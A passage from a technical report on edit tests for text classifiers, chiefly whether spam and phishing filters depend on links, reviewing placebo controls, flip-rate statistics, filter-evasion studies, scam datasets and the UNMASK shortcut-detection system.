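People have to check whether each edit changed the correct label, preferably without knowing which version is the original. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had three workers judge each edited sentence pair and discarded about 9% of the data. A second language model can do some of this checking. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used one to approve automated edits, and 94 of the 100 approved edits audited had kept the correct label.

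The experimenter should report how many edits failed the check. Messages that make sense without their link pass more often than messages built around one, so the discarded messages may be those in which the link matters most.

### How much a placebo can change the conclusion

The most thorough case for placebo edits comes from medicine. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) edited 919 medical exam questions and measured how often a language model, DeepSeek-R1, changed its answer. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence in each question. The difference was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the first rate would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

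The size of the placebo edit affects how often the answer flips. Yang and colleagues had another model paraphrase 100 patient descriptions, changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens. When the question was whether the patient could manage at home, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as more tokens changed. The real edit's effect would therefore look too small beside a larger placebo and too large beside a smaller one. To prevent this, they measure the share of tokens that the real edit changes in each text and have the paraphrase match it to within half a percentage point.

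They used this control to repeat an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice, using two language models. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for exclamations and other colourful language on the smaller model. Repeating the same prompt is a weaker control. The edits had more effect than the model's random variation between answers in 14 of 24 comparisons, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when the edits were compared with paraphrases instead. A fine-tuned spam classifier normally gives the same output each time it sees the same message, so repeating the message would show nothing.

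A placebo can have a larger effect than the real edit. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a test in which a small French language model received a list of French–English word pairs before each question in English. The list raised the model's score by 2.33 percentage points, but a list of unrelated statements raised it by 2.60.

A strict control could also hide real effects. Yang and colleagues point out that some of their paraphrases change the meaning slightly, which makes the control stricter than intended. To check whether the method could still detect a strong effect, they swapped the patient's gender and then asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than under the paraphrases, so the method does detect a strong effect. A link test can include a similar check by replacing the body of a ham message with that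 of a known spam. If the label rarely changes, something is wrong with the set-up. If a link edit has no more effect than its placebo, the test has failed to distinguish them, but this does not prove that the link has no effect.

### Measures

Let xᵢ be one of n original messages and xᵢ′ its edited copy. The classifier gives each a label f and a spam probability p. The flip rate is

F = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ′) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

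where 1[…] equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they don't. The paired probability change is

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (p(xᵢ′) − p(xᵢ))

The excess flip rate is the link edit's flip rate minus the placebo's, and the same subtraction works for Δ. Because Δ averages positive and negative changes, it can be zero even when the link raises the spam probability of some messages and lowers that of others. Plotting the individual changes, or counting the flips in each direction separately, helps reveal this.

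Two further measures separate adding a link from removing one. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding a link produces a spam label:

PS = P(f(x with a link) = spam | x has no link and f(x) = ham)

The probability of necessity is the chance that removing the link takes the spam label away:

PN = P(f(x without its link) = ham | x has a link and f(x) = spam)

Both are flip rates on a restricted set of messages. For PS, the experimenter leaves out any message the classifier already labels as spam, since it can't flip to spam.

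Balkır and colleagues define these probabilities for a classifier's predictions, as this report does. Joshi and colleagues define them for the correct label, and comparing the two versions helps to decide whether a flip is a mistake. In Balkır and colleagues' example, "I hate women", the word "women" should not be sufficient for a label of hate speech, because most sentences that mention women are harmless. But it should be fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. Links in phishing emails are similar. A harmless link should almost never turn ham into spam, so a high PS in such a test is a fault. A high PN may be appropriate if the messages are dangerous only because of their links.

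### Why scores reveal more than labels

As the invented message from a colleague showed, a link can change the score without changing the label. Yang and colleagues found the same effect with gender when they asked a language model, Qwen3-32B, whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the person to a woman consistently shifted the model's scores towards "nurse", by about half a unit of log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Yet swapping gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, so the model would look almost unbiased on that figure alone. Few answers changed because most scores were much more than half a unit from the threshold.

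Log-odds also help to compare messages that start from different probabilities. Suppose a link adds 4 units to the log-odds of every message. Adding the link to a ham message with a spam probability of 0.05 raises the probability to 0.74 and changes its label to spam. Removing the link from a spam message at 0.999 lowers the probability only to 0.95, so the label stays the same. The link has the same effect on the log-odds of both messages, but it would seem decisive in the first and irrelevant in the second if the test recorded only labels.

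### A worked example with invented numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an experimenter takes 200 ham messages without links and 200 spam messages with links, all of which a classifier labels correctly. She makes two copies of each message. For ham, she adds a harmless link to one copy and a placebo of equal length to the other. For spam, she deletes the link from one copy and a stretch of different text from the other.

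| | Ham, link added | Spam, link removed |
|---|---|---|
| Flips under the link edit | 130 (65%) | 36 (18%) |
| Flips under the placebo edit | 14 (7%) | 10 (5%) |
| Flips under both | 12 | 6 |
| Flips under the link edit only (b) | 118 | 30 |
| Flips under the placebo only (c) | 2 | 4 |
| Excess flip rate | 58 points | 13 points |
| 95% interval | 51 to 65 points | 8 to 18 points |

The excess flip rate equals (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

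SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For the ham messages, this gives a standard error of √(120 − 116² / 200) / 200, or about 3.6 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of 58. The formula uses b and c because both edits start from the same messages. If a publication gives only the totals, a reader can treat them as two independent samples, which widens the margins slightly, from 7.1 and 5.4 points to 7.5 and 6.1.

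Yang and colleagues use the bootstrap, which works for any measure. The software draws 200 messages at random with replacement, keeping each message's results under both edits together, then recalculates the difference. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of these differences form the interval. For differences in probability, they use a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error.

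In this example, a link is often enough to make the classifier predict spam, but it is seldom necessary. Adding a link changes most ham predictions to spam, far more than adding other text of the same length does, while 164 of the 200 spam messages are still classified as spam after their link is removed. The harm therefore falls mainly on people who send legitimate links. If 30% of the ham in a mailbox had links and behaved like the test messages, the links would send about 17% of all ham to the spam folder (0.30 × 0.58).

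The classifier may give links substantial weight in spam even if removing them rarely changes the label, because most spam has several cues and any of them may be enough to keep the label. Cheng and colleagues measured this kind of redundancy in reviews of Kindle books. A positive word raised the chance of a positive label by 0.55 on average when the other positive and negative words were equally numerous, but by only 0.24 when the other positive words outnumbered the negative ones by three. The classifier's spam probabilities would help to check for this. If removing a link from spam lowers the log-odds of the message being spam about as much as adding one to ham raises them, links have the same weight in both, and the other cues explain the difference in how often the label changes.

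Suppose the experimenter also tries the stricter placebo, the string with most of the link's words and all its digits, and it flips 60 of the ham messages. The excess over this placebo is then 35 points, which would come from the form of a web address. The other 23 of the original 58 points would come from the words and digits.

### How many messages, training runs and features

The number of messages depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a 95% interval of ±w, the experimenter needs about

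n = (1.96 / w)² × (d − e²)

messages, where d is the share that flips under exactly one of the two edits and e is the excess flip rate. With the invented results, a margin of 5 points takes about 400 ham messages but only 235 spam messages. Small effects need more. If 4% of messages flip only under the link edit and 2% only under the placebo, it takes about 1,200 messages to have an 80% chance of a significant result. When no message flips at all, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 messages.

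Testing a single filter is enough to learn whether that filter relies on links, but a claim about a training method or a dataset needs several models that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes their starting conditions. Testing more messages doesn't make up for having too few models. Suppose five such models have excess flip rates of 58, 49, 66, 61 and 41 points. The average is 55 and the standard deviation is 10, so the 95% interval for the average runs from 43 to 67. With the same standard deviation and only three models, the margin would be 25 points either way. Three is a common number, and Ravuru and Srivastava use it too. Three models are enough to show that a result appears in only one run, but too few to measure the average precisely.

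Testing many features raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose an experimenter tests five forms of link: full addresses, "www" addresses, bare domains, shortened links and numeric IP addresses. If none has an effect, there is still a 23% chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, which Yang and colleagues use, divides the 5% by the number of tests. If the five p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.038 and 0.30, only the first is below the new limit of 0.01.

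The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th of m with 0.05 × k / m, and accepts every result up to the last one below its limit. The limits here are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four results pass. The procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among accepted results to 5%, which suits a search for features to investigate further. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it is better for a claim that a specific filter mishandles a specific kind of link.

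### Where the method comes from

Edit tests for text classifiers took their present form around 2020. Kaushik and colleagues wanted better training data, so they paid crowdworkers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and the reverse, with instructions to keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. One neural network trained on the original reviews was 79.3% accurate on originals but only 55.7% accurate on the revised ones. After training on both kinds, it reached 81.7% and 92.0%. Researchers call the combined set counterfactually augmented data. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) reported that such data is weakened when workers rely on simple patterns and change only some of the features that matter.

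In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to build contrast sets for ten datasets by editing test examples slightly, usually in ways that change the correct answer. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited examples. One person could produce roughly 1,000 examples in about a week. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's outputs while editing, because the edits then drift towards that model's peculiarities. They also stress that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't prove that there is none. A link test has the same limit, because a classifier that ignores twenty kinds of link may still react to another.

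*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, which borrows from software testing and has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the prediction, such as adding a harmless link to ham. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the prediction in a stated direction, such as replacing a harmless domain with a known phishing domain. The last two need no labelled messages, because they only compare predictions with each other. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts these edits to large language models.

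Language models now write many of the edits. *iFlip* (2026) describes a system that revises a text over several rounds until the classifier changes its label. The first rounds add the most flips, and after the fourth, the text diverges from the original faster. Such a system is useful for finding weaknesses, but its flip rate isn't evidence about links, because it keeps trying edits until the label changes.

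## Spam and phishing detectors when links are altered or missing

Since at least 2004, security researchers have edited spam to see whether filters still catch it. They usually want to know how easily a spammer could get past a filter, so they try many edits and count a success when any of them works. The edit tests described above instead apply one edit, chosen in advance, to every message. A filter that ignores links completely can still fail badly when researchers try many edits.

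A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests a detector on the same messages before and after removing or masking only their links. It also found none that tests a filter on the same spam before and after a language model rewords it. The closest evidence comes from attacks on word-based filters, detectors trained with and without link features, and a 2026 study of scam texts, many of which don't depend on a link.

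### Good words added to spam

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many words a spammer would have to add to a blocked message to get it past the filter. A good word is one that occurs mostly in legitimate mail.

Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of that month. The first, a naive Bayes filter, is a close relative of Graham's word-weighting filter. The second, a maximum entropy filter (now usually called logistic regression), adjusts all its weights together to separate spam from ham. They set each threshold so that the filter labelled 10% of the ham as spam, a high rate that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive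 Bayes filter.

Both filters add up one weight per feature and compare the sum with a threshold. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through.

| | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight towards spam | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Largest weight towards ham | −0.13 | −0.63 |
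| Words needed, chosen without access to the filter | 112 | 149 |
| Words needed, chosen after about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Words needed, chosen after more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The more accurate filter was easier to defeat for an attacker who could send test messages. Most of that filter's weights were small, but a few were very large. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words to defeat it.

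Lowd and Meek only added words to messages, so they didn't measure the effect of deleting a spam cue such as a link. Judging roughly from the weights, deleting the maximum entropy filter's heaviest spam feature from a message would lower the score by 0.54, more than half the reduction the median blocked message needs to pass the filter. Lowd and Meek don't identify that feature.

Their results also help in choosing a placebo edit. Random dictionary words pushed messages towards spam, probably because much spam at the time already contained them. Adding seven such words would have raised the naive Bayes score by about 0.05 on average, two-fifths of the weight of that filter's heaviest spam feature. Adding seven of the most common English words would have lowered the score by less than 0.01. An everyday sentence would therefore have been a reasonable placebo for this filter, unlike a string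 of random words.

Lowd and Meek attacked a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter by adding up to 100 words from the most effective lists to each spam message. The naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter 99.9% less. They then retrained both filters with 5,000 recent messages, in which the spam contained words from these lists. On new spam with words from the same lists, the filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. If a filter is retrained often, the results of an edit test can go out of date just as often.

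### Why one heavy weight is cheap to defeat

The two Hotmail filters are both linear, which means that their score has the form

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

where xᵢ is 1 if the message has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the feature's weight, and w₀ is a constant. In the example below, a message is spam if g is 0 or more.

Consider two invented filters with five features: a link and the words "free", "winner", "urgent" and "claim". In both, w₀ is −3.

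| | Link-heavy filter | Even filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a link | 4 | 1.2 |
| Weight of each word | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Score of spam with all five features | 3 | 3 |
| Score of the same spam without its link | −1 | 1.8 |
| Score of ham with a link and none of the words | 1 | −1.8 |

The two filters give the original spam the same score, but the link-heavy filter lets it through once the link is gone, while the even filter blocks it until three of the five features are gone. The last row matters more to people who send legitimate mail, because the link-heavy filter labels every message with a link as spam. The weight it gives to links causes these false alarms and also makes it easy to defeat.

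Battista Biggio and others at the University of Cagliari have studied how evenly a linear filter spreads its weights. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, define weight evenness as

E = (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) / (d × the largest |wᵢ|)

E is 1 when all weights are equally large and 1/d when only one is nonzero. It is 0.30 for the link-heavy filter and 1 for the evenly weighted one.

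One experiment used TREC 2007, a public collection of about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam emails, to test filters that looked for 200 words. Each filter was a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to leave a wide margin between the two classes. One version penalized the largest single weight during training, which evens out the weights. In a simulated attack that could change a limited number of words in each spam message, this version's detection declined most slowly.

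A spam filter's score on unaltered email doesn't show how well it will hold up under attack. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, trained eight linear filters on 10,000 emails from TREC 2007, combining two training methods with four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. All eight performed about equally well on the next 10,000 emails, which were unaltered. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew every weight and changed words in the spam. As the number of changed words rose, the filters' detection fell at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words held up best throughout. After 30 to 50 changes, depending on the filter, every spam message got through.

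A small vocabulary can make a filter easier to defeat. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) started from 500 words and picked smaller sets either for accuracy alone or for both accuracy and the number of changes an attacker would need to make. The two kinds of filter were about equally accurate on unaltered email, but the second kind always caught significantly more spam under attack. A developer who drops words because the link already carries the same information may likewise save computing time but make the filter depend more heavily on the link.

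Zhang and colleagues also found that the evenness of a classifier's weights was almost uncorrelated with the average number of words an attacker would have to change. They measured both in 200 linear spam classifiers, each trained on 200 emails, using a slightly different formula for evenness. They suggest the correlation may be weak because evenness is calculated from the weights alone and ignores the data. For example, 86% of the spam in the SMS Spam Collection has no link, so even if a classifier put a heavy weight on links, most of those spammers would have no link to remove. The 200 classifiers may also have been too similar in evenness for a correlation to appear, since they differed only in their training emails, whereas Demontis and colleagues deliberately changed the training method.

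Evenness is therefore a weak guide to how a filter treats links. Comparing the link's weight with a typical message's distance from the threshold is more informative.

### An attacker's search and a tester's fixed edit

Suppose an attacker may try edits e₁ to e_m on a spam message x. The attack succeeds if

f(eⱼ(x)) = ham for at least one j

where f is the filter's label. A tester who studies links chooses a single edit, such as deleting the address, and records whether that edit changes the label. With the same edits available, the search can never succeed less often than the fixed edit, and it usually succeeds far more often. If each of 50 edits flips 2% of messages, independently of the others, a search through all 50 succeeds on 64% of them (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). None of the 50 features would be important to the filter.

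The success rate also depends on the search method. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports two automated attacks on the same logistic regression classifier and the same 498 emails:

| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 89% | 89% |
| Accuracy under attack | 2% | 84% |
| Share of words altered | 22% | 5% |

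The classifier looks defenceless against the first attack but fairly robust against the second. Neither figure isolates the effect of links, because the software could alter any words to fool the classifier. Much of the damage was also superficial. After a preprocessing step cleaned up the text, the classifier correctly labelled 406 of the 431 emails that had fooled it in the first attack.

Attack studies also tend to test only whether spam can be made to pass as ham. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter any spam message but no ham, which is realistic for a spammer. Their test therefore can't reveal the fault found in the ten-message test of RoBERTa, where a link was enough to get legitimate messages classified as spam. A filter could withstand every attack by labelling all messages with links as spam, and it would score well in a study that counted only missed spam.

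### Detectors trained without link features

Researchers can also study links through an ablation, in which they remove the link features from the detector and leave the messages unchanged. The similar comparison of AURA with its text model alone showed that links helped that design, but it did not show how any one email's label would change without its link.

Newer datasets make it easy to remove link features and retest a classifier. In *MeAJOR Corpus*, Mendes, Maia and Praça (2025) merged older collections into a set of 135,894 phishing and legitimate emails. For each email, they list the number of links, the average and maximum length of the addresses, and the number of subdomains. They trained four kinds of model on different subsets of the dataset's features. A model that combines many decision trees achieved the best F1, 98.34%.

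An ablation can miss a classifier's reliance on links, because a model trained without them learns to use other cues. In a dataset where the words "click here" accompany every link and never occur without one, a model trained on everything might put all its weight on the link. A second model trained without link features would put that weight on "click here" and score just as well, so the ablation would make links seem unimportant. Deleting the links from the test emails and running the first model again would reveal its reliance on them.

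Other detectors use little besides links. Mendes and colleagues describe a study in which Naswir and others identified phishing emails with 91% accuracy from properties of the emails' web addresses and some basic metadata. The phishing emails came from one collection and the ham from the Enron corpus, so, as with AURA, some of that accuracy may come from differences between the sources.

Berjawi and colleagues point out that such a detector can't catch phishing that is entirely in the text. They also cite work by Sabir and others in which specially crafted addresses misled classifiers that read only the address. Every version has a link, so this work tests link identity, but it again uses links chosen as an attacker would choose them, by searching for ones that fool the classifier.

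### Scams that move the victim to a messaging app

Some scams don't need a link to a fake website. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) collected 175,430 scam conversations from four Reddit communities where people post screenshots of messages they receive. The screenshots date from June 2020 to December 2025, and software extracted the text.

Lu and colleagues divide the scams into two groups. Click-based scams are meant to get the victim to open a link at once, for example with a notice about an unpaid road toll or a parcel that needs a new address. In reply-based scams, the scammer starts a conversation, perhaps with a message that seems meant for someone else, and asks for money only after gaining the victim's trust. Reply-based scams make up about half of the collection and grew by an average of 100% a year, compared with 57% for click-based scams,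 although part of both increases may come from more people reporting scams.

Reply-based scams can also contain links, often to WhatsApp or Telegram, where the phone company can't see the rest of the conversation. Millions of people use these services legitimately, so the domain alone is poor evidence of a scam, and blocking it would also block many harmless messages. A detector has to use the surrounding conversation to classify such a link.

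The software found 31,288 links in the collection, so at most 18% of conversations had a detected link. That is surprisingly few, since about half of the scams are click-based. The text extraction probably missed many links, and users often crop their screenshots or black out parts of them. The collection is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many scams work without a link.

### What VirusTotal had on record

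Lu and colleagues looked up every link on VirusTotal, a service that gathers assessments from more than 70 antivirus products. VirusTotal had no analysis of most of them:

| | Links | Never analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 15,078 | 7,693 (51%) |
| 2025 | 16,210 | 14,651 (90%) |
| Total | 31,288 | 22,344 (71%) |

Of the 8,944 links with an analysis, 5,729 had never triggered a warning from any product. At least one product had flagged the other 3,215, which made up about a tenth of all the links, with or without an analysis. A detector that only checked links against these records would have had no reason to act on the remaining nine-tenths.

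Some of those are not mistakes, because the links include ones to Google, Facebook, Apple and the messaging apps, which antivirus products have no reason to flag. Others go through link shorteners such as bit.ly, which hide the destination. The remaining links are spread across many domains, with the 15 most common accounting for only 21% of the total, so blocking a domain after someone reports it stops few other scams.

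These figures describe gaps in a shared database. They don't measure how any particular spam filter would respond to the messages, because filters often combine a database lookup with other signals.

### Language models as scam filters

A language model can also act as a filter when prompted to label a message. Mendes and colleagues mention ChatSpamDetector, by Koide and others, which gives GPT-4 the raw text of an email. It was 99.70% accurate on a private dataset with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails. Like the RoBERTa classifier with its 99% accuracy, it could have relied heavily on links or not at all.

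Lu and colleagues obtained much weaker results on their scam texts. They asked four models whether each text looked like a scam, without giving them any examples. The harmless messages came from Topical-Chat, a set of human conversations released by Amazon's Alexa team.

Meta's LLaMA 3.3 did best. It missed 6.9% of the scams and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless messages. The newer LLaMA 4 Scout missed more than twice as many scams. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 18.8%, the most of the four, and content restrictions in its interface prevented it from assessing another 6,149 messages. Mistral Fraud, which its developers had fine-tuned to detect fraud, wrongly flagged 60.2% of the harmless messages. According to Lu and colleagues, working spam filters usually keep both error rates below 1%, and none of the four models did.

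All four models had the most trouble with wrong-number scams, which typically open with a name and a greeting. Postal and toll scams, which usually include a link, were among the easiest. This pattern is only weak evidence that the models treat links as a sign of a scam, because postal and toll scams also follow fixed scripts, mention fees and demand quick action, while the opening of a wrong-number scam looks like ordinary conversation. If many links were missing from the extracted text, the models recognized some click-based scams without seeing a link.

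Lu and colleagues didn't edit any messages, so they can't separate these explanations. To do so, they would need copies of the postal scams without their links and copies of the wrong-number messages with a harmless link added.

Another limitation is that the harmless messages come from Topical-Chat, which consists of conversations about general topics, whereas many legitimate texts with links come from banks, delivery companies and doctors' offices. LLaMA 3.3's false alarm rate of 0.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often it would label a real delivery notice as a scam.

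## Edit tests on other text classifiers, with natural and planted shortcuts

Researchers have run edit tests on classifiers that compare sentences, flag toxic comments and rate films. In some studies they looked for natural shortcuts, which were already in the training data. In others they planted a shortcut, so they knew beforehand what the classifier could have learned.

### How UNMASK finds and tests a shortcut

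Most edit tests begin with a person's hypothesis, such as "this filter relies on links". UNMASK, a system built by Ravuru and Srivastava, searches for hypotheses as well as testing them. They tried it mainly on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for the task described earlier of deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained two language models on this task, RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT, three times each.

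The software first shows 5,000 training pairs to the language model GPT-4o, in batches of 40 and without their labels. For each batch, GPT-4o suggests up to five surface patterns and writes each as a line of Python code that returns true or false. One of these rules returns true if the second sentence contains "no", "never" or a similar word. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code fits the description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if it doesn't. Because the rules are code, anyone can see exactly what each one tests. For example, one rule's description mentions contradictory absolute terms in the two sentences, but its code returns true when only one of the sentences has a word like "never" or "nothing".

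GPT-4o suggested 625 rules, and 172 remained after the software removed duplicates and faulty code. The software then looks for rules that correlate with a label, using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed. Because 172 rules and three labels require 516 tests, it corrects for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and it keeps only rules with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. It runs this search on 70% of the pairs and repeats the test on the other 30%. It then drops rules that are true for more than 90% of the pairs with their label, since these may be part of the label's definition, and rules that point to the right label less than 35% of the time. The ten highest-scoring rules go on to the next stage.

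Up to this point the software has only examined the data. To find out whether a model might use a rule, it collects counter-examples: pairs in which the rule is true but its usual label k is wrong. It compares

P(model predicts k | rule true, correct label is not k)

with the corresponding rate for pairs in which the rule is false. If the model predicts k significantly more often when the rule is true, the rule passes. All ten rules passed for both models. This still doesn't prove that the models use them, because the counter-examples may be unusual in other ways.

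The last stage is the edit test. GPT-4o rewrites sentence pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and the rule's own code confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without seeing the correct label. If its answer is wrong, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For the accepted edits, the software computes the paired probability change for the rule's usual label. A model counts as using the feature if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test is significant at the 1% level. A full run on MNLI cost less than $10 in language model fees.

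### Nine features on BERT, six on RoBERTa

| Feature | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift, BERT (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over 50% of words shared | Follows | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% overlap in vocabulary | Follows | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
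| "Never", "nothing" etc. in only one sentence | Contradicts | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute terms in both, negative in only one | Contradicts | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Is", "there" etc., then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" etc., then "never" or "always" | Contradicts | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
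| "Always", "every" etc., then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The strength of a correlation does not reliably predict how much BERT uses it. The three features with the largest shifts have odds ratios between 3 and 3.5. These features are also very common. For example, 89% of pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first share more than two words.

In the last row, the feature with the highest odds ratio failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The conclusion is right, but this feature is weak evidence for it. Its average shift on BERT was larger than that of two features that passed, and it failed because the test had only 27 pairs. By their calculation, a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they measured. An 80%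 chance at the 1% level would require about 120 pairs. The odds ratio is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 90, because the feature's published precision and coverage imply that the rule was true for only about six pairs in the held-out data, five of them contradictions.

The comparison between the two models is better evidence, because both received the same edited pairs. Removing "no" and "none" from 78 pairs lowered the probability BERT assigned to contradiction by about 7 points and left RoBERTa's almost unchanged. RoBERTa's results are less clear for the other two features confirmed only on BERT (p = 0.10 and 0.17), so it may use them a little.

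There are other reasons to read the shifts with caution. UNMASK has no placebo edits. It also takes the original pairs from the training data, where a model tends to be overconfident, and compares them with edited pairs that the model has never seen. Some of the edits may also have changed the correct label. In the audit mentioned earlier, 45 of 50 MNLI edits kept the label, as did 49 of 50 edits to a set of online comments. If a model correctly followed the label in the other 10% of MNLI edits, and its probability for the original label fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 each time, those edits alone would produce an average shift of about 10 points. Their true contribution is probably much smaller, because the five failures were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely". RoBERTa also didn't respond to the 78 pairs, which suggests that editing alone doesn't always produce a shift.

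Ravuru and Srivastava warn that the shifts overstate the effect of single features. If a text contains several of the suspected patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once, and each removed feature gets credit for the whole shift. In one published example, a single rewrite of a sentence pair about temples in Nepal removes four features.

On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, all ten features passed on both models when each was removed together with any other suspected patterns. These features included mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation. Removing interjections in this way lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but the effect was no longer significant when GPT-4o removed only the interjections.

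### Why sentiment words seemed to have no effect

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two film review datasets, SST-2 (single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews), training one BERT model on each. The selected rules matched words such as "terrible" and "superb" and had an average odds ratio of about 5. Five rules on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples for an edit test, and none passed. The average shift was only 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

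They had expected this result. They reasoned that sentiment words express what the classifier is supposed to detect, so a test for shortcuts should find nothing. They also write that the models have learned to ignore these correlations. But if the words are a legitimate signal, a good classifier should respond to them, and a test that measures this response should not give zero.

A simpler explanation is that the edits leave the classifier plenty of other evidence. An edit that removes "terrible" has to keep the review negative, so it leaves the complaints about the plot and the acting in place, and IMDB reviews average 231 tokens. Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.999 probability of being negative, and "terrible" contributes 2 units of log-odds. Without the word, the probability is still 0.993. That fall of 0.6 percentage points is close to the IMDB average and far below the 3-point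 threshold, even though the word has a substantial effect on the log-odds.

Two other results in the paper fit this explanation better than the paper's own. On CivilComments, the edit test confirmed that BERT relies on insults such as "idiot" and "stupid"; removing them lowered its probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so the test can confirm a legitimate signal. In another experiment, erasing the information about the eight word features from the numbers that BERT computes for each IMDB review lowered its accuracy from 92% to 72%. That drop would be hard to explain if BERT had been ignoring sentiment words.

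The zeros therefore show that BERT's predictions didn't depend on any one group of sentiment words while the rest of the review remained. BERT may still have used sentiment, and the result doesn't establish that the test can tell a shortcut from a legitimate signal.

### A link rule in UNMASK

UNMASK has not been applied to spam, but the SMS Spam Collection can illustrate what would happen to a rule such as "the message contains http or www". As in the original experiments, the sample has equal numbers per label, with all 747 spam messages and 747 of the ham messages.

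About three messages in a batch of 40 would have a link, so GPT-4o could easily suggest the rule. The statistics would support it. Based on the link counts given earlier, the held-out 30% would have about 32 spam messages with links and probably no ham messages with links. The probability of this happening by chance is less than one in a billion. The rule is true for 14% of the spam, well under the 90% limit, and nearly every message it selects is spam.

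The rule could then fail the screening on counter-examples, which here are ham messages with links. The most recent count found only two in the whole collection. If both were in the training data, the classifier may have memorized them as ham. It would then make no mistakes on them, and the software would discard the rule before editing any messages. So the screening works worst for a correlation with almost no exceptions. An experimenter would have to skip this stage or add ham with links from another source.

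Suppose she skips it, and GPT-4o removes the links from 100 spam messages. In invented numbers, the average spam probability falls by 9 points, and the changes have a standard deviation of 30 points. Then

t = −9 / (30 / √100) = −3.0

and the p-value is about 0.003. The software would conclude that the classifier uses links. If most of the messages had other strong cues, such as "free" and "winner", the average might fall by only 1 point, and the software would conclude that it doesn't.

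Both results would come from removing links from spam. UNMASK doesn't add features to texts that lack them, so it could miss the kind of fault that the ten-message test found in ham. An experimenter would have to make those additions herself.

### Planted shortcuts in bot detection

With a natural shortcut, nobody knows beforehand whether a classifier depends on it. Ravuru and Srivastava partly addressed this by choosing models that other researchers had already examined for the same shortcuts. A planted shortcut gives a firmer reference for checking the test's result, because the experimenter controls how often the cue and the label occur together.

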